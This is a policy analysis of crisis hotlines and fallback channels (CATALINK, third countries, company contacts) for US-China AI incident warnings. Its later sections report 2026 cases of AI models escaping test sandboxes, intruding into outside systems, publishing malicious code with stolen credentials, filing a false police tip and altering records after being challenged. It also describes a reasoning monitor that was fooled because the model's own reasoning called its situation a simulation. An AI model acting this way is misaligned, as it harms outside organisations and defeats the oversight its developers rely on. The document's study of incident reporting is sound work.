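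Outside help could weaken a direct line. A government that expects Washington to step in has less reason to maintain its own link, and it may hold out in the hope that the Americans will press its rival first. But two governments may instead turn to Washington because they already refuse to talk to each other and have no one else to ask. If reliance on Washington has displaced any direct lines, they are the political ones. The DGMO line has survived decades of American involvement, probably because the two armies have weekly business that no foreign diplomat could handle for them.

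Akhtar also describes whom Pakistan would call as a crisis grew. At the diplomatic stage, its foreign minister would speak to Beijing. A call to Washington might follow but would matter less, because Pakistan no longer regards the United States as an impartial crisis manager. If fighting spread across the international border, Pakistan's prime minister would talk to China's president while Pakistani generals called the US defence secretary. In each case, another government would decide what to tell New Delhi.

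She asks whether the two countries can stop depending on outsiders and, in case they can't, proposes a formal multilateral mechanism that includes the United States and China. She acknowledges that each side might see the other's partner as biased. To reduce this concern, she would add neutral states or international organisations and hold regular meetings, so that members could see one another acting fairly.

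More members would make the mechanism look fairer but could slow it down if they had to agree on what to say. This matters less if the intermediary only delivers messages. Both sides have to trust a mediator's judgement, because it weighs claims and proposes terms. A courier only passes on a text, and the receiver can check with a digital signature that the text is unchanged. For an AI incident, the courier's role is easier to fill. There is also no outside power with the kind of influence over both the United States and China that Washington has had in South Asia.

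### CATALINK

CATALINK, the system that the Institute for Security and Technology promotes, is meant to keep working when ordinary networks fail. Wehsener and Mishra (2023), in *Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications*, set out how it would operate:

1. Governments negotiate when and how to use it, and their leaders exchange encryption keys in person.
2. A head of state sends a message from a dedicated device called a Puck.
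3. A component called the broker checks which networks are available and normally sends the message over ordinary links in secure form.
4. If those links are down, the broker uses a backup called ROCCS, a global wireless mesh in which radio stations pass the message along from one to the next.
5. The other leader reads it on a second Puck.

Regular tests and training would keep CATALINK ready. The Swiss and German foreign ministries have supported the work and sponsored a workshop in London in May 2023 with experts from countries including the United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan. No state is known to have adopted the system. Wehsener and Mishra call it a concept, and the institute was still promoting it in June 2024.

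Some people at the workshop wanted governments to first update the hotlines they already have, such as the one between the Indian and Pakistani foreign secretaries. Others thought the system might be more useful to military commanders than to heads of state. The record of the Indian, Pakistani and Korean leaders' lines supports the second view.

The mesh would be valuable if a malfunctioning AI model disabled the networks the main channel runs on, but it would not help if a government chose not to reply. Participants noted that some states may not want open lines because they use the risk of war to gain an advantage.

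### Three routes for an AI incident

Washington and Beijing could prepare three kinds of fallback: third governments, government AI institutes and contacts between companies. None has been tested for urgent AI warnings between the two countries, so the case for each is based on analogy and on what its staff could do.

A third government would be most useful as a courier when one side had ordered its officials not to talk. Singapore and Switzerland are plausible choices because both have working relations with Washington and Beijing. Britain has more technical expertise in its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, but Beijing might object to an American ally, as Akhtar expects India and Pakistan to object to each other's partners. The courier could delay a message, or read it if the sender had not encrypted it. It would also need its own duty officer on nights and weekends.

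AI institutes have staff who would understand a warning about a model, but they belong to the governments whose lines have failed. If CAISI held the American end of the main channel, as Elmgren and Koh propose, it could not also serve as an independent fallback. A contact between institutes would help if a cable broke or nobody answered at the main office. It would probably fail if a government ordered all communication to stop, as North Korea did in 2020.

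Companies could act fastest in some cases. Suppose an American model had copied itself to servers rented from a Chinese cloud company. The developer's security team could tell the cloud company which machines to shut down, and neither government would have to decide anything. This resembles the line between the Incheon and Pyongyang air traffic controllers, who discuss only the aircraft they are handling. But the developer could not promise that American forces had no part in the intrusion. Its lawyers might hold back details, and export rules could prevent it from sharing some technical data. Both governments would need to settle in advance what companies may send without a licence.

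Using several routes at once raises both the chance that a message arrives and the chance that it leaks. Suppose each route has a 70 percent chance of delivering the message within an hour and a 5 percent chance of leaking it, and that the routes succeed or fail independently.

| Routes used | Chance that at least one delivers | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 5% |
| Two | 91% | 10% |
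| Three | 97% | 14% |

On these invented figures, the second route is well worth using, but the third raises the chance of delivery by only 6 points while raising the chance of a leak by about 4. Extra routes would help less if they tended to fail together, as the Korean lines did after 2013. Two routes through the same government may be little better than one, so the second should run through a third country or a company.

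Leaks can do harm even when the message is harmless. Chun's office revealed that North Korea had answered the pink phone, and Chun used this as evidence against North Korea. A North Korean officer who learned of this would have a reason not to answer next time. The UN Command had been more careful in 2024, confirming only receipt. Governments could make that the standing rule for any AI fallback channel, with an exception for warnings that the public needs. Warnings about unfixed flaws should go only to people who can fix or block those flaws.

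Every route should carry the same numbered text, and the people relaying it should not paraphrase, to avoid the kind of dispute Seoul had with the UN Command. They also need to know what they may say. A company engineer could confirm a server address but should refuse to discuss blame. A third government could report that Beijing had received the message, without guessing at Beijing's intentions.

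Officials will also improvise. Wehsener and Mishra report that diplomats' back channels sometimes run on WhatsApp and Signal, usually on personal phones, which are easier to hack than a dedicated terminal. A ban would probably fail during an incident. A more realistic rule would let officials use informal messages to tell the other side to check its official routes, but no informal message would commit either government until one of the desks had confirmed it.

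## How far the lessons carry over to AI incidents

The South Asian and Korean hotlines are a useful guide to AI incident channels only if the evidence about them is good and AI incidents resemble the events they handled. The evidence is thin, and AI incidents differ most from those events in the hours or months before anyone makes a call.

### How strong the hotline evidence is

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) calls for a line between the two countries but gives two reasons for caution. Governments keep most crisis messages secret, and nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline to see what would have changed.

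Ruhl examined the evidence at greater length in a review for Founders Pledge, a charity that helps technology entrepreneurs decide where to give. Washington and Moscow have never published a full list of the times they used their hotline, so researchers see only what the governments chose to release. He also found no study that compared crises with a hotline to similar crises without one. Even that comparison could mislead, because governments whose relations are improving are more likely both to install a hotline and to settle their disputes peacefully.

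The most complete record comes from the Six-Day War of 1967, because all the messages Washington and Moscow exchanged over their hotline during the war are now public. Ruhl coded 85.7 percent of them as crisis management, 4.8 percent as threats or escalation, and 9.5 percent as mixed or unclear. These percentages match 18, 1 and 2 messages out of 21, so coding one message differently would change a category's share by almost five percentage points.

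The coding also describes each message's purpose, which may differ from its effect. Ruhl notes that two scholars reached opposite conclusions about the effect of the exchange of 10 June 1967. Desmond Ball thought its reassurances might have prevented a superpower confrontation, while a later study by Miller concluded that the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment.

One reported Cold War case closely resembles the BrahMos accident, though the story seems to come from a British tabloid and Ruhl gives it little weight. On 28 December 1984, the Soviet Union supposedly used the hotline to tell Washington that it had launched a missile by mistake. The missile appeared to be heading for Hamburg but crashed in Finland. If the story is true, Moscow did what India failed to do in 2022.

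A few cases can disprove a general claim, but they cannot show how often a line works. The prime ministers' line went unused in 2019, so installing a line does not ensure that leaders will use it. But suppose a hotline had helped in three crises out of three. A line that helps only 37 percent of the time would still produce that record about once in twenty tries (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

The cases are also less independent than their number suggests. North Korea's ten silences were all decisions by one government, under three leaders from the same family, so they are better evidence about that government than about hotlines in general. The surviving record also makes hotlines look worse than they are, because an unanswered call in a crisis ends up in memoirs, while two local commanders who settle a shooting by phone seldom make the news. Retired officers who used the hotlines may, however, exaggerate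 how useful they were.

Ruhl suggests filling the gap with experimental wargames, in which researchers randomly give some teams a working hotline and others a broken one. He estimates that a game with 100 to 200 players would cost $25,000 to $50,000. Such games could show whether a message clears up a misunderstanding. They would be less informative about whether anyone would answer, because a volunteer faces no political consequences for taking a rival's call.

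### Ruhl's two scenarios

Ruhl's article describes two situations in which the United States and China might want an AI hotline. In one, an American autonomous military system malfunctions in the South China Sea, or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese armed forces that the system's behavior is unintended.

India and Pakistan's experience applies almost directly to this case. The machine belongs to an armed force, which knows roughly where it is and can say that nobody ordered its behaviour. The message has to reach officers, and the main obstacles would again be authority, delay and disbelief.

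In the other scenario, China learns that a third country's leading civilian laboratory has trained a very advanced model. The model has started to behave strangely, amassing resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China wants to call Washington, and the two governments may have only minutes to act.

No call on the South Asian or Korean hotlines resembled one between two governments about an AI system from a laboratory in a third country. Neither government would own the system, so neither could confirm what it was or switch it off. An agreement that required each country to report accidents involving its own models would not cover the call. The two governments would need a clause for warnings about other countries' systems, and one of them would need a way to reach the laboratory's government at any hour.

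Ruhl also proposes an AI version of the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons. It could include advance notice of major AI training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. These notices, like those India and Pakistan give of missile tests, would not cover accidents such as the ones in his two scenarios.

### Who notices first

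In the main AI incidents that companies disclosed in 2026, the developer did not know what its own system was doing, whereas an army knows when it has fired a missile. The Indian air force knew of the BrahMos launch at once, and India then took two days to acknowledge it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three of the American developer's models entered the real systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the test machines connected. The earliest intrusion was in April. Anthropic began looking for such cases only on 23 July, two days after its rival OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

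Anthropic found all three incidents by the next day and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had noticed nothing. In August it found a fourth intrusion, from January, which its first search had missed.

OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agent. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, citing public reports, says about a week passed between the agent's escape and OpenAI's discovery that its own testing was responsible. By then the affected organisation had contacted the FBI. In a letter to Anthropic, member of Congress Casar (2026) cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams had seen the models communicating without authorisation earlier, in late May, and had not escalated it.

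Another case did almost no damage but took even longer to report. On 18 July an Anthropic model had the task of inventing and carrying out sample tasks on random web pages. It sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and was not forwarded to detectives. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

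| Incident | Who noticed first | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion by an Anthropic model, January | Anthropic, in August | At least six months before anyone noticed |
| Intrusion by an Anthropic model, April | Anthropic, in July | About three months before anyone noticed |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, July | Apparently the victim | About a week before OpenAI knew its own agent was responsible |
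| False tip to the Philadelphia police, 18 July | Anthropic | 81 days before the police knew |

A foreign government can also be the first to learn of an incident. According to the American broadcaster KRDO, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that an Anthropic model it was testing had tried to persuade real people to run malicious code, and had altered earlier records after someone challenged it. If those people had been in China, a hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have included Britain, the government that had the facts. Washington would have needed a rule about whether to pass on a British report before checking it with Anthropic.

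These delays create a problem that did not arise in the missile cases. Suppose OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese company's systems and Beijing had asked Washington about it on the second day. OpenAI could have answered honestly that it knew of no such agent, and American officials would have passed that on. Five days later they would have had to take it back, and Beijing would have had good reason to think the first answer was a lie. Officials should therefore first reply only that the developers are checking, and give a time for the next message.

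An enquiry from a foreign government could be very useful simply because it prompts a company to search its records. Anthropic's records had contained evidence of the April intrusion for about three months before a rival's public disclosure prompted the company to look, and it then found the evidence within a day. But the fourth intrusion shows that a quick search can miss something, so a desk that finds nothing after a day should not report that nothing happened.

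Companies may notice incidents sooner. In September Anthropic reported that its new live monitors, which can block a model's actions, reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in the incidents. Another set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst case. The model's reasoning repeatedly described its situation as a simulation, which led the monitor to the same conclusion.

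### Incidents without a clear place or author

The BrahMos missile crossed one border and landed near one town, so India knew which government to call. An AI incident can have victims whose location nobody knows. In the worst of Anthropic's cases, a model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. The model used stolen credentials to get further into the company's systems, although it had no information about the company when it published the package.

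An official required to report harm in China would first have had to find out who ran those 15 systems and where. Waiting for the answer would have delayed the warning, but sending it immediately might have alarmed Beijing about a package that had never reached China. The operators of the software library were better placed to respond. Their security systems removed the package automatically, and Anthropic later sent them technical details. When an incident spreads through a shared service, calling the service's operators may do more good than calling any government.

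Responsibility for an AI incident can also be harder to assign. The Indian state owned the missile and employed everyone involved in launching it. In Anthropic's cases, the developer had trained the models, another company had built the tests, and the models had chosen the targets. If two such companies were in different countries, each government might expect the other to report. The operating rules could prevent this by requiring both governments to report and accepting two reports of the same event.

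AI incidents can also last much longer than a missile's flight. Anthropic's test runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a prompt warning could have interrupted some of them. Once the BrahMos had landed, a call could only have explained it, but a late warning about an AI incident is still useful because a stolen password keeps working until someone changes it. The two organisations that Anthropic reached began repairs with its help, even though months might have passed.

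Intent is also less clear in AI incidents. An officer can say whether his army meant to launch a missile, but a developer may be unable to say why its model attacked a real company, even with a complete record of the run. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also conceded that it should not have relied on a model's own statements to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

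India's explanations of the BrahMos launch also changed, and outsiders could suspect a cover-up. Anthropic changed its account because it had studied the evidence for longer, but a foreign government might not be able to tell that kind of revision from a cover-up. The desks should number each explanation and mark it as provisional, so that a correction looks like part of the procedure.

### Why a company might delay

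Chatham House, the London think tank, points out that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. Governments cannot coordinate a response to a threat they don't know about. India's government itself kept quiet about the missile, but an AI company could keep quiet about an incident before any official knew of it. China might then blame the United States for withholding information that the US government never had.

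A company has commercial reasons to delay reporting an AI incident. An early report may frighten customers, attract lawsuits or show competitors a weakness. Its engineers will also want to be sure of the facts before they call a government. If the victim hasn't noticed the incident, the company may be the only one that knows about it.

Companies behaved better in 2026 than these incentives might suggest. Anthropic disclosed intrusions that two of its three victims had not noticed, and it contacted all three within three days of finding the intrusions, including a weekend. Fortune reports that the company also briefed the White House on the cases that involved American government agencies. But the public knows only about incidents that companies chose to disclose or that someone else discovered, so the table above would omit any intrusion that a company successfully hid.

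Casar's letter says that by early September Anthropic had not told him how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year, or whether it had informed any government body. Nor had it given him its internal rules on when to report incidents to the government. Casar was demanding more disclosure, so his account of the company's response is hardly neutral. But an American official would need the same information before promising Beijing a prompt warning.

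### What governments can make companies report

The 2026 incidents would have tested the reporting laws in both countries. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the Chinese rules with those in the United States and the European Union. It found no comprehensive federal AI law in the United States, where California and New York have passed their own laws. The European deadlines come from a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

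| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |

The American reporting deadlines are short, but the reports go to state governments. California officials would have to pass a warning to Washington before anyone could send it to Beijing, and a state agency has no reason to know who operates the hotline. The California deadline would probably not have applied to the intrusions of 2026, since nobody's life appeared to be at risk. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and an AI incident channel should have the same rule.

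China's emergency plan of February 2025 names AI security as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention", but a company can't work out from that alone when to phone a regulator. In September 2025, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards issued more detailed guidelines. They sort incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity, and they recommend automatic real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. In October 2025, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks.

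Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules require incident reporting but deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. The country's main regulation on generative AI covers services offered to the public. The intrusions of 2026 all happened during tests, and several involved versions of models that the public was not using. The AI rules might therefore not clearly apply to a similar accident at a Chinese laboratory, even if other laws did.

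The four Chinese severity levels could still help. If American and Chinese officials agreed on the level at which one government must notify the other, a Chinese regulator could apply a scale it already uses. The United States would need an equivalent scale, and California's focus on death and injury would exclude an intrusion that stole data or disabled a company.

A government may be able to command a company much faster than it can learn that something is wrong. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that effectively forced it to switch off two models three days after their launch, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. The White House reportedly phoned the company at about 1 p.m. that day. Washington could probably use the same power to stop a dangerous American model within hours of a Chinese request. But in the same month, evidence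 of the April intrusion was unread in Anthropic's records.

Both governments could close part of this gap with a domestic rule requiring developers to report any unauthorised entry into outside systems, including during tests, to the agency that runs the hotline. Chatham House also recommends standing emergency powers that would start automatically under defined conditions, including the power to demand data from companies quickly. A broad reporting duty would bring in many trivial reports, such as the false police tip. But the agency could filter them before deciding what to send abroad, and a trivial report does much less harm at home than it would on a hotline to a rival.

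### A timed example

Suppose an American laboratory is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets onto the internet, enters a Chinese shipping company's systems, and copies a database and some passwords. Nobody at the company notices. CAISI and the CAC each staff their end of the line at all hours.

The table uses published delays where they exist. The three hours for approval come from the wait for the generals' call in May 2025, which is only a rough guide to how long American officials would take.

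| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From entry until the laboratory finds out | 90 days | Published: about three months for the April intrusion |
| From discovery until the laboratory tells CAISI | 3 days | Published delay in contacting victims in July; assumes that CAISI hears at the same time |
| CAISI gets approval to send a message | 3 hours | Borrowed from the DGMO call of 10 May 2025 |
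| CAISI writes, translates and sends it | 1 hour | Assumption |
| The CAC acknowledges it | 10 minutes | Assumption |

The acknowledgement arrives more than 93 days after the intrusion, but only about four hours after CAISI learns of it. Measured from when the laboratory finds out, the total is about 76 hours, and the laboratory accounts for 72 of them. Making the last two stages instantaneous would save 70 minutes, and giving the duty officer standing permission would save another three hours.

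A bad line would make a larger difference. If the AI incident channel required 48 hours' notice, as the Defense Telephone Link does, the time from discovery to acknowledgement would rise from 76 hours to about 123, with the notice period taking up almost two-fifths of it. A line that someone always answers is therefore worth building, but making it even faster would help very little in this case.

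Suppose instead that the shipping company notices the intrusion first, after a day, and reports it to the CAC, which asks CAISI whether an American system is involved.

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From entry until the shipping company notices | 24 hours | Assumption |
| The company tells the CAC | 4 hours | Assumption |
| The CAC writes, translates and sends its question | 1 hour | Assumption |
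| CAISI acknowledges it | 10 minutes | Assumption |
| CAISI asks the developers, and one finds the test run | 24 hours | Published: Anthropic's search of 23–24 July |
| CAISI gets approval to answer | 3 hours | Borrowed from the DGMO call |
| CAISI writes, translates and sends the answer | 1 hour | Assumption |

Beijing gets an acknowledgement about 29 hours after the intrusion and an answer after about 57. The hotline matters much more here because the two governments use it twice. If both the question and the answer needed 48 hours' notice, the answer would take about 151 hours. The laboratory's search is the least certain stage. If it took a week, as it took OpenAI to recognise its own agent, the answer would arrive more than eight days after the intrusion, even if the hotline added no delay.

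Serious incidents will probably look more like this second case. A hospital notices within minutes when its computers stop working, while a company may never notice that someone has copied its database. The intrusions of 2026 were mostly quiet, so the long delays in detecting them probably overstate how long a destructive incident would stay hidden. Such delays are more typical of the early stage of an incident, when an agent has stolen passwords but not yet done visible damage.

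Even 57 hours is too slow to stop an agent like Anthropic's, whose longest run involved about 34 hours of active work. The two governments could shorten the delay by letting the CAC send technical details of the intrusion with its question and by requiring developers to search for a match within two hours. If CAISI also had standing permission to answer, it could reply about 32 hours after the intrusion. The shipping company would account for 28 of those hours.
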